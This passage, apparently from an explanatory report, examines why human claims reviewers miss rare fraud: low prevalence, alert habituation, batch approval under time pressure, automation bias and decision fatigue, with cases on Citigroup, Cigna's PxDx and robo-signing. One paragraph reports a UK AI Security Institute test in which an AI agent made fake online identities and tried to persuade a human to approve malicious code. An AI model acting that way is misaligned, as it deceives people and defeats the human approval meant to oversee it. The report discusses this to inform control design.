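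But an average of 10% can include kinds of fraud that are much rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. On the flood day, the $48,000 claim is one of 2,251, or 0.04%. The 27% figure doesn't predict how often reviewers would catch large claims, because the players weren't doing a job and a large amount is easier to recognise than an unfamiliar object in an X-ray. But the result suggests that reviewers who are good at catching common frauds may still be poor at catching an unusual one.

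Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward answering "no target" was almost one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Each confirmed "no target" presumably reminded them how rare targets were. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes drift the opposite way and put more borderline cases in the rare category. Claims reviewers who did this would refuse more honest claimants.

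The experiment in their review that most resembles a fraud check asked people whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar person, much as a reviewer compares a claimant with an identity document. People became worse at catching rare mismatches only when they received feedback. A claims reviewer gets partial feedback, because only honest claimants complain. No experiment in the review reproduced that arrangement exactly, but in one, researchers falsely told participants that they had missed targets, and the participants became more willing to report one. Hearing only about wrongful refusals could plausibly make a reviewer more willing to approve claims.

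A shifted criterion may not fully explain why reviewers miss rare fraud. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Their paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A reviewer whose mind is wandering has no useful impression of the claim to compare with any criterion, so asking them to be more suspicious would achieve little.

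Telling reviewers that their work is important probably achieves little. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they search for rare things. Rewards help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones, but prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward. Another option is to add seeded test claims so that reviewers encounter fraud more often, an approach close to the one in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

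### False alarms

Reviewers also decide how seriously to take a flag before they read the claim behind it. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to either every alarm or none.

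Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones in advance. If a response is worth its cost for one alarm, it is worth it for all of them. On the insurer's normal day, a six-minute examination of an average flagged claim prevents a loss of about $114 (10% of $1,200, times the 95% chance of catching a fraud). That is far more than a reviewer earns in six minutes, so the team should examine every claim, not the one in ten it would examine if it matched its effort to the queue's precision.

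Suppose reviewers match by properly examining a randomly chosen share of flagged claims equal to the model's precision and approving the rest. This would also undermine attempts to catch more fraud by lowering the model's threshold.

| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Share of claims examined | Frauds examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Worked case | 25 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Lower | 40 | 3.3% | 1.3 |

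With the lower threshold, the model flags 15 more frauds a day than in the worked case, yet the reviewers examine about half as many frauds. Real reviewers wouldn't be this mechanical. They can look at a claim's details before deciding how much time it deserves, and they have to make a decision on every claim, whereas a person can ignore an alarm. Matching on a claims desk would therefore affect the time spent on each claim and the number of documents opened, but not the number of completed decisions.

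Evidence from hospitals supports the general pattern. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. The alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks, are closer to claims review because checking alerts is the analyst's main job. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts who face a steady stream of weak alerts start to write rules that suppress whole categories of alert, skim the list by severity, and rely too much on the software's severity scores. A claims reviewer who skimmed in the same way would read only the claims with high fraud scores and miss the $48,000 claim.

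Estimates of the share of security alerts that are false vary widely by source. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites a qualitative study of analysts that puts the share near 99% and industry reports that put it at 40% to 45%. If analysts took alerts seriously only as often as alerts are true, they would take seriously about one in a hundred under the first estimate and more than half under the second.

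The evidence that false alarms make analysts' decisions worse is also thinner than the wide use of the term "alert fatigue" suggests. Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' perceptions that their own decisions get worse, and similar accounts from practitioners. Most of the 87 core studies in their survey test software for screening alerts, and only a few took place in working security centres. The studies are good evidence that analysts take shortcuts, but they don't show how many attacks analysts miss as a result. They also didn't include auditors or fraud analysts, whose losses are easier to count in money.

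### Repetition

Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians respond less to repeated alerts, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The data included almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders had already appeared for the same patient in the same year.

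Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower rate of acceptance among clinicians, so two more would correspond to roughly half the acceptance rate. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference.

After dismissing a reminder, clinicians had an 88% chance of dismissing a repeat of it, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. The researchers compared different clinicians and did not vary the reminders experimentally, so some of this pattern may come from differences between the clinicians' patients. They also did not check which dismissals were mistakes.

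For a payer, the closest parallel is a claim that the model flags again every time a document arrives. A reviewer who approved the claim last time gives the new flag little weight, even if the new document should change the decision. The 2,000 small claims in the flood are a different kind of repetition because each comes with its own documents, so Ancker and colleagues' 10% figure doesn't apply to them directly.

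Researchers found little sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a particular reminder. Of six newly introduced reminders, acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, which was for flu vaccination. Patients who came in later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and clinicians who already received thousands of alerts a year may have become used to the format long before these were introduced. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

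Experiments with security warnings show this decline, which psychologists call habituation, more clearly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), students installed apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. The analysis covered the 102 students who took part on at least half of the days. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, including permission to charge purchases to their credit card.

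At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. By the end of the three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among students who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% among those who saw a warning whose appearance kept changing. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation did not require a large number of warnings. Their responses partly recovered after a day's rest, but not enough to stop the decline.

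The students knew the rule, and the permissions varied between warnings, but the first group saw the same warning design each time. A claims screen similarly presents new facts in a familiar layout. However, the students wanted the app and the warning was an obstacle to getting it, whereas a reviewer's job is to read the claim. The fall from 87% to 55% over three weeks therefore probably overstates the decline that would occur on a claims desk.

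People can become habituated to a warning almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found that visual processing dropped sharply after only the second exposure. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation can also carry over from ordinary notifications to security warnings that resemble them, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Reviewers could likewise respond less to the $48,000 claim if it appears on the same screen, in the same format and with the same reason for the flag as hundreds of $40 claims.

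Changing the look of the screen at random might keep reviewers alert, but it would also slow them down when they look for the amount or the invoice. Newton and colleagues found that doctors quickly dismissed alerts that arrived at the wrong moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. A change in appearance is more useful if it conveys information, such as that this claim is a thousand times larger than the last one.

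### Similarity

A large claim could be easier to find among many identical small ones. Duncan and Humphreys proposed in 1989 that visual search gets harder as the target looks more like the items around it, and easier as those items look more like one another. A red dot among identical green dots is obvious at a glance, unlike a dark green dot among dots of many different greens.

Whether a reviewer notices the fraudulent $48,000 claim among 2,000 claims of $40 depends on what the list shows. The large claim stands out if the list has a column of amounts, but it may look exactly like the others if the list shows only the date, the type of claim and the reason for the flag.

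Even a column of amounts gives less protection than the coloured dots suggest. A reviewer can see only part of a list of 2,251 claims at a time, and the varied amounts of the usual 250 claims break up the uniform background. Most signs of fraud are also harder to see than a large amount. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* describes a standard laboratory task in which people look for a letter T among Ls. The letters share features, so people have to search actively for the T. A forged invoice among genuine ones is similarly hard to find, and the reviewer also has to open each document to see it.

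Many claims systems show one claim per screen, so an unusual claim stands out only if the reviewer remembers the previous ones well enough to notice a change. People are bad at this once they have settled into a rhythm. In a 2013 online experiment that Vance and colleagues review, participants repeatedly dismissed the same message in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. Duncan and Humphreys' principle therefore supports showing unusual values next to typical ones, but it gives little reason to expect that a reviewer who opens claims one at a time will spot the exception.

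### What more reviewers would change

More staff would solve the time shortage on the flood day, but most of the effects described here would remain. With 38 reviewers instead of five, each would see about 59 claims instead of 450. Habituation builds with every exposure, so a shorter run of similar claims should weaken it, and a larger team could also give people longer breaks from the queue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study of British hospitals that offers some support. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and observed them at only one point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

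Hiring more reviewers would not make fraud more common among the claims each one sees, so all 38 would have the same reason as the original five to adopt a strict criterion for calling a claim fraudulent. Hiring would not reduce probability matching either, because that depends on how often flags prove correct. The payer would have to improve the model or flag fewer honest claims to change these two effects. Alerts would also look just as similar, because every new reviewer would use the same screen.

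A second reviewer on every claim would not necessarily catch most of the fraud the first one missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together did not improve their detection of rare targets. Two reviewers who work separately might do better. If each misses 31% of fraud, as in the strictest row of the earlier table, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about 10% of it. But if they read the same documents after the same long run of honest claims, they will often miss the same frauds, and the share missed by both could be much closer to 31%.

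## Approving in batches under queue pressure

On the flood day, each of the insurer's five reviewers has 360 minutes to decide about 450 flagged claims. A reviewer who approves hundreds of them with one click may not have planned to do so that morning. Several smaller steps lead to this, and each makes sense to someone short of time.

### From single decisions to one click

Suppose the manager wants the queue empty by evening. A reviewer starts with the $40 claims, spends six minutes on each of the first ten and finds nothing wrong. That takes an hour and leaves about 41 seconds for each of the other 440 claims.

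The reviewer then concludes that the unopened claims are probably honest too, because the first ten were honest and had the same amount, the same kind of receipt and the same reason for the flag. Ten honest claims are weaker evidence than they seem. If one claim in ten were fraudulent, as the model's score of 0.10 implies, a reviewer would still find ten honest claims in a row about 35% of the time. The ten are also evidence only about similar claims, and claims flagged for the same reason aren't necessarily similar.

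After that, the reviewer filters the list by the reason for the flag, selects every row and approves them all with one confirmation. If the $48,000 claim was flagged for the same reason, the insurer pays it along with the others.

Nobody complains about a mistaken approval, so a reviewer who makes ten checks before approving a batch hears nothing to suggest that ten were too few. The reviewer may approve the next batch sooner, and may come to think that five checks are enough.

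### What changes in a batch

| | One claim at a time | In a batch |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer decides | Whether this claim is honest | Whether the group looks normal |
| What happens to a claim nobody opens | It stays in the queue | The insurer pays it |
| Effort needed to object | Refuse the claim and give a reason | Find the claim, take it out of the group, then refuse it and give a reason |
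| Who seems responsible | The reviewer who opened the claim | The model, the first reviewer or the second approver |

A reviewer can be right about almost every claim in a group and still make an expensive mistake. If the 2,000 small claims are honest and the remaining one is not, a reviewer who approves all 2,001 is right about 99.95% of the claims, but the wrongly approved claim accounts for 37.5% of the money.

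Batch approval also reverses the default. When reviewers handle claims one by one, the insurer doesn't pay a claim until somebody acts on it, unless a deadline forces payment. Once a reviewer selects every row, the insurer pays each claim that nobody removes, so claims the reviewer overlooks get paid.

Objecting to a claim takes more work than approving it, and batch approval increases the difference. A reviewer can approve 440 claims with one click, but questioning one of them means searching the list, opening the documents and delaying work that was almost finished. Some software makes this worse by offering no way to approve only part of a batch.

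Responsibility is the least visible of the four changes, and it depends partly on how far people trust the software.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the first kind of error in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

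Training in the use of AI doesn't remove it either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with advice from a chatbot. Half received sound advice throughout, and the others received advice with planted errors in three cases. Diagnostic scores averaged about 85% in the group given sound advice and 73% in the other. The trial was small and used invented patients, but the doctors had all taken a course on AI and were free to ignore the chatbot.

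On a claims desk, the push to approve too much comes from things on the screen other than the flag. A fraud score of 0.05 looks reassuring, particularly next to scores of 0.10, and so does a heading that groups claims as similar. If the software suggests a decision for each claim, or ticks the approval box in advance, the reviewer has a recommendation to follow. Automation bias doesn't straightforwardly explain the excess approvals, because a flag is a recommendation to be suspicious, and a reviewer who simply deferred to the flag would refuse too many claims.

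### Divided responsibility

Many payers require a second person to approve large payments or batches. The second approver may see a single line with the number of claims, the total and the first reviewer's name. It's natural for the second approver to assume that the first reviewer read the claims, for the first reviewer to count on the second to catch mistakes, and for both to assume that the model has already picked out anything serious.

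Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested a similar arrangement in *Lean back or lean in?* Their 42 participants looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half checked boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. Towards the end, the robot missed some defects. Participants working alone found 4.2 of these on average, compared with 3.3 for those working after the robot. Both groups spent about as long on the boards and looked at as much of them, so a log of their activity would not have shown the difference. Participants worked for only a few hours, and the robot's marks may have changed how they searched, but the task is similar to reviewing claims that a model has already screened.

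Making people answer for their results can help, depending on which results they answer for. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students run a simulated flight with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who did not have to justify anything. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. A payer that judges reviewers by the number of claims they close therefore can't expect this to make them more careful about fraud.

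People who approve the work of AI agents now face the same problem. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, who runs security at the financial technology company Infineo, says his AI coding system can produce dozens of changes a day that require human approval. He expects people to start approving them in bulk because "maybe 99%" of what they see is fine, though this figure is a guess and he offers no measurements. He considers overwhelmed reviewers a bigger threat to ordinary companies than agents that deliberately manipulate them.

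Second approval also relies on the first approver being a person. According to the same article, an AI agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake online identities and tried, but failed, to persuade a human to approve malicious code. A payer that lets software agents hold accounts in its claims system should still prevent them from supplying either of the two approvals.

### Less time, more approvals

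The best evidence that time pressure changes real decisions comes from the US patent office. Examiners get a fixed number of hours for each application, about 19 on average. A promotion typically cuts that time by 10% to 15%, because the office expects senior staff to work faster. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed the same examiners through successive cuts, which avoids comparing naturally strict examiners with lenient ones.

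With less time, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions, raised fewer time-consuming objections, and granted more patents. Frakes and Wasserman found that the additional patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that the increase did not come simply from experienced examiners dropping needless objections.

The mechanism applies well to claims. A patent examiner must find evidence and write an argument to reject an application, while granting it ends the work. A reviewer who approves a claim also avoids having to justify a refusal. The size of the effect can't be applied to claims, because the flood cuts the time per claim by 87%, from six minutes to 48 seconds, and a patent examiner never has to decide in under a minute.

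Loan officers have a task closer to claims review. *Making sense of soft information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2019) examines lending at a large US credit union, where officers record impressions of borrowers that the financial data don't capture. Officers used this information less well when they were busy, and the loans turned out worse. The credit union did not assign busy periods at random, so the study is weaker evidence about cause than the patent research. It still suggests that reviewers under pressure do worse at the part of their work that a model can't easily replace.

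Time pressure favours whichever decision takes less work, so it wouldn't increase approvals everywhere. A payer can change which decision is easier. If reviewers could refuse a claim with one click but had to write a paragraph to approve it, a long queue would probably lead to wrongful refusals.

### Whether tired reviewers approve more

Managers often blame tiredness for poor decisions late in a shift. Decision fatigue is the idea that each decision uses up mental effort, so people increasingly settle for the easiest option after making many decisions. Unlike time pressure or the weaker response to repeated alerts, decision fatigue should appear even when the reviewer has enough time and the cases vary.

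In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges, whose day had two meal breaks. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. Refusing parole keeps things as they are, so tired judges seemed to be falling back on the default.

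The order of the cases offers another explanation. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to win parole at any time of day, tended to come last before a break.

In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) identified a further problem with the original study. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. A judge who wants to finish before lunch will avoid starting a case that looks long, so a disproportionate share of the cases just before a break are quick refusals. Glöckner simulated judges who never got tired but planned their time this way, and found a substantial drop in favourable rulings. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect, which means a smaller one is still possible.

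The same illusion could arise on a claims desk, but in the opposite direction. If reviewers leave difficult claims for the next morning, most of the decisions in the last hour will be quick approvals. A manager who plotted the approval rate by time of day would see it rise at the end of the day and might blame tiredness, even if every reviewer applied the same standard throughout.

Bank lending decisions are closer to claims work. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) examined 26,501 requests from borrowers to change their loan terms. Credit officers approved fewer requests around midday than early or late in the day. Refusal was the easier option, and the researchers estimated that these decisions cost the bank about $500,000 in a month, because borrowers with new terms would have repaid more. The data come from one bank. If tiredness built up with each decision,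 it should not have eased by late afternoon unless breaks or lighter work helped the officers recover. The midday requests may also have differed in ways the data did not capture.

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson and colleagues (2025) reported a stricter test, using records from a national telephone service where nurses judge how urgently callers need care. The system assigned calls nearly at random, so nurses late in a shift did not receive systematically different callers. The researchers also published their hypotheses and methods before the analysis, so they could not pick whichever comparison happened to show an effect. They found no credible sign that nurses' judgements changed as decisions accumulated. Their statistical tests favoured the absence of the predicted effects by more than 20 to 1.

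This evidence gives payers good reason to worry about the time per claim, but little reason to treat decision fatigue as an established cause of wrongful approvals. The study with the strongest design found no effect, and the studies that did find one could not rule out other explanations. However, the strongest study looked at telephone nurses, who hear a different story on every call, so it does not show that a reviewer can read 400 identical claims without losing attention. Breaks may still be worthwhile for that reason, and because people need them, but they won't make up for a daily target that allows 48 seconds per claim.

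### Citigroup's 711 warnings

One of the clearest examples of a person dismissing a group of alerts comes from share trading. In May 2024, two UK regulators fined Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London-based trading company. The regulators were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

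On 2 May 2022, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars, and the software created orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion. To check the size, the trader looked at a field that normally shows the total value. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

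A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft. The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader could therefore dismiss all 646 soft warnings with one click, without reading them, but could not let some orders through while checking others.

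The whole list filled about 40 screens. The most useful warning was at the very bottom and concerned the total value of the orders, which had passed a limit of $100 million. Because of the missing price data, it showed no amount, only a message that the total could not be found.

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. A second window then showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had meant to sell. The trader clicked "OK". This is a reason for a claims desk not to rely too much on displaying a batch's total. The total can expose a large claim among small ones, but only if the reviewer reads it and knows roughly what it should be.

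Several groups were supposed to notice the mistake afterwards. The trading system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. The team that normally watched for these was on leave and had handed the work to a desk whose main job was serving outside clients. That desk did not escalate the alerts. While prices fell, it phoned colleagues and checked the news to find out why. Another team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, received no reply and followed up four hours later.

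The trader found the error on a different screen about 15 minutes after entering the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a European share index. The firm's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of such orders since 2013. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup added a $4 billion limit there eleven days after the incident.

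An incident in May 2018 had already exposed weaknesses in the monitoring. The PRA notes that staff handled alerts one after another because the system did not rank them by value or urgency. They dealt with one half of a pair of matching orders and did not see the alert for the other until the market had closed, which cost the firm $2.7 million. The two fines totalled £61.6 million and covered wider failures in the firm's trading controls.

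The case differs from a hidden fraud because the order was a typing error, and the trader who made it also dismissed the warnings. Those warnings were accurate, whereas nine in ten flags in the worked case are false positives. Neither regulator says that the trader was tired or had seen too many warnings that week, so the incident is not evidence that alert fatigue caused the loss. It does show how a badly designed screen lets someone dismiss hundreds of alerts at once, and how several teams can each leave a problem to others. The FCA added that a hard limit on the total would also reduce the risk of someone abusing the system to commit a crime.

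### Cigna's PxDx system

Former employees of the US health insurer Cigna say the company itself designed the batches. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, investigated the system with The Capitol Forum in 2023, using internal records and interviews. The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), consists of a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for refusal, and a Cigna doctor signs the refusal.

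According to the records, Cigna doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes per claim. One former Cigna doctor said of the process, "We literally click and submit," and added that 50 claims took ten seconds. A spreadsheet listed 121,000 refusals by one doctor in the first two months of the year. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

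Cigna used the PxDx system to cut costs. An ordinary refusal goes through a nurse and a doctor, and former executives said that processing one can cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for cheap tests without review had therefore been less expensive than refusing them. Signing refusals in bulk made them cheap. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. In another document, it predicted that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

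Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, did appeal after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody lost care because the reviews took place after treatment. It denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. When patients sued, the company told CBS News that the case was "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist. In its answer to the court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process both to help pay for common, low-cost tests and to decide whether certain services were medically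 necessary.

One ruling in the lawsuit matters for any payer that promises human review. Some of the plaintiffs' health plans stated that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this condition because doctors used the system. The judge rejected that reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), finding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

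The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge must assume that most of what the plaintiffs allege is true, so it does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge also dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that their claims had never gone through it, and those plaintiffs offered no evidence in reply.

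The case was still open in the autumn of 2026. Another plaintiff left in August (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026), leaving two. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to argue between 29 October 2026 and 15 March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs can represent a wider group of patients. The existing schedule set a trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

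PxDx denied claims, so its mistakes fell on patients, who at least knew that Cigna had not paid. When a reviewer approves a fraudulent claim in a batch, no one has a reason to complain. Cigna's doctors were also following the software's recommendation, while a reviewer who approves flagged claims in bulk is overriding it. But as in batch approval, the doctors' signatures made each denial look like an individual decision when, according to ProPublica, nobody had made one.

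### Robo-signing

Batch approval can happen without a bulk button, as it did at American mortgage companies. In many US states, a lender that wants to repossess a home must give a court a sworn statement about the debt, signed by someone with personal knowledge of the records. After the housing crash, lenders needed huge numbers of these statements. In 2010, it emerged that a GMAC Mortgage employee had testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute during normal working hours. He had not checked most of the facts he swore to, and no notary was present when he signed.

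The practice became known as robo-signing. In *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court upheld a penalty over one of this employee's statements. US banking regulators examined about 2,800 files at 14 mortgage companies for their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) and found staff signing statements without knowing whether they were accurate. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

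The regulators also found that the borrowers in their sample were seriously behind on their payments. Most of the unread statements may therefore have been right that the borrower was behind, just as most flagged claims are honest. This helps explain how the practice could last, since a signer who checked a few files would usually have found a genuine debt and had little reason to expect anything different in the rest.

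No model had flagged these documents, and the signers were not looking for fraud. Each document also had its own signature, so this was not batch approval in the strict sense of one action for many cases. A payer that removes the "approve all" button but keeps the same target could likewise get 400 separate clicks and no more reading than before.

### When batching is reasonable

Batch approval can be the right decision for small claims that really are alike. A $40 claim with a fraud score of 0.10 loses the insurer an average of $4 if approved unexamined. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, a six-minute examination also costs $4, but it prevents an average loss of only $3.80 because the reviewer misses 5% of frauds. Examining all 2,000 small claims would take 200 hours and cost $8,000 to save $7,600. It would also take those hours away from the usual 250 claims, where an examination prevents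 an average loss of about $114.

Cigna made much the same calculation before it introduced PxDx, when it paid for cheap tests without review because checking them cost more than paying. Its critics object to the later practice of signing refusals in bulk, also without review. Batching is much easier to justify for approvals than for refusals, because a mistaken payment of $40 costs an insurer little, while a mistaken refusal can leave a patient with a bill of several hundred dollars and months of appeals.

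It also depends on the claims being independent. If one person sent all 2,000, the insurer may lose the full $80,000, and an hour spent finding out who sent them is worth far more than an hour spent checking ten receipts. Regular batch approval can also attract fraud, since anyone who learns that the insurer pays $40 claims unread has a reason to submit more of them.

An insurer can openly approve a batch as a decision to accept a small known loss, but it should record the approval that way and show that nobody examined the claims individually. If the records instead list 2,001 claims as reviewed by a named person, auditors will overestimate how much checking took place, and the model may learn from 2,001 decisions that nobody made. The economic argument also applies only to the 2,000 small claims. The $48,000 claim has an expected loss of $2,400, far more than six minutes of a reviewer's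 time costs, and being flagged for the same reason as the others doesn't justify including it in the batch.

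## Ranking claims by expected loss

Reviewers will examine the $48,000 claim properly on the flood day only if it is placed ahead of the other claims. One obvious way to do this is to sort claims by expected loss, which is the probability that a claim is fraudulent multiplied by the money lost if the insurer pays it. The expected loss is $2,400 for the large claim (0.05 × $48,000), $120 for an average ordinary claim and $4 for each of the 2,000 small ones. Sorting by expected loss is a form of risk-based prioritisation, which orders or routes claims by the harm they could do instead of by when they arrive.

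### Three orders for the same queue

The first three rows of the table assume the team examines 300 claims on the flood day for six minutes each and catches 95% of the frauds among them. All 250 ordinary claims count as average, and the large claim arrives last. In the fourth row, the team doesn't rank the claims and spends 48 seconds on every claim.

| Method | Claims examined that day | Position of the $48,000 claim | Average loss prevented |
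|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 300, mostly small | 2,251st | $4,800 |
| Fraud score | 300, mostly small | 2,251st | $4,800 |
| Expected loss | The large claim, all 250 ordinary claims and 49 small ones | 1st | $31,000 |
| 48 seconds each | All 2,251 | Any | $13,300 |

Sorting by score achieves nothing here because 2,250 claims share the same score. In a real queue the scores would vary, and sorting by them would catch more fraud than reviewing claims in order of arrival, but the large claim would still come last. Sorting by expected loss prevents more than six times as much loss with the same 1,800 minutes of work.

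Sorting by amount alone would give the same order in this example, and it needs no model. But it ranks claims wrongly when scores differ widely. A $3,000 claim with a score of 0.05 has an expected loss of $150, yet it would come before a $1,000 claim with a score of 0.40 and an expected loss of $400. A payer with no confidence in its scores could still reasonably start with the amount.

### When a review is worth its cost

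A high expected loss doesn't by itself justify a review. The reviewer might not detect the fraud, the insurer might be able to recover the money later, and the review might stop an honest claim. The full calculation, where *p* is the probability of fraud, is:

net benefit = (*p* × amount × share that can't be recovered later × chance of detection) − ((1 − *p*) × chance of stopping an honest claim × harm of stopping it) − cost of the reviewer's time

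The insurer should examine a claim if its net benefit is positive. If more claims qualify than the team can handle, the team should start with the highest net benefit and work down until time runs out. If some reviews take longer, the team should rank claims by net benefit per minute instead. A claim worth $300 that needs an hour would then come after an ordinary claim worth $106 that needs six minutes.

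For the worked case, suppose that the insurer can't recover money once it has paid, that reviewers cost $40 an hour, and that stopping an honest claim does $50 of harm. The reviewer described earlier who catches 95% of frauds also stops about 9% of honest claims.

| Claim | Loss prevented | Harm to honest claimants | Reviewer's time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000, score 0.05 | $2,280 | $4.28 | $4.00 | $2,272 |
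| $1,200, score 0.10 | $114 | $4.05 | $4.00 | $106 |
| $40, score 0.10 | $3.80 | $4.05 | $4.00 | −$4.25 |

Examining a $40 claim would do more harm than good even if the reviewer worked for free. A claim with a score of 0.10 has to be for more than about $85 to justify a review. Only 251 of the flood day's claims qualify, fewer than the 300 the team can examine. The earlier case for paying the small claims unread therefore still holds, provided they are independent of one another.

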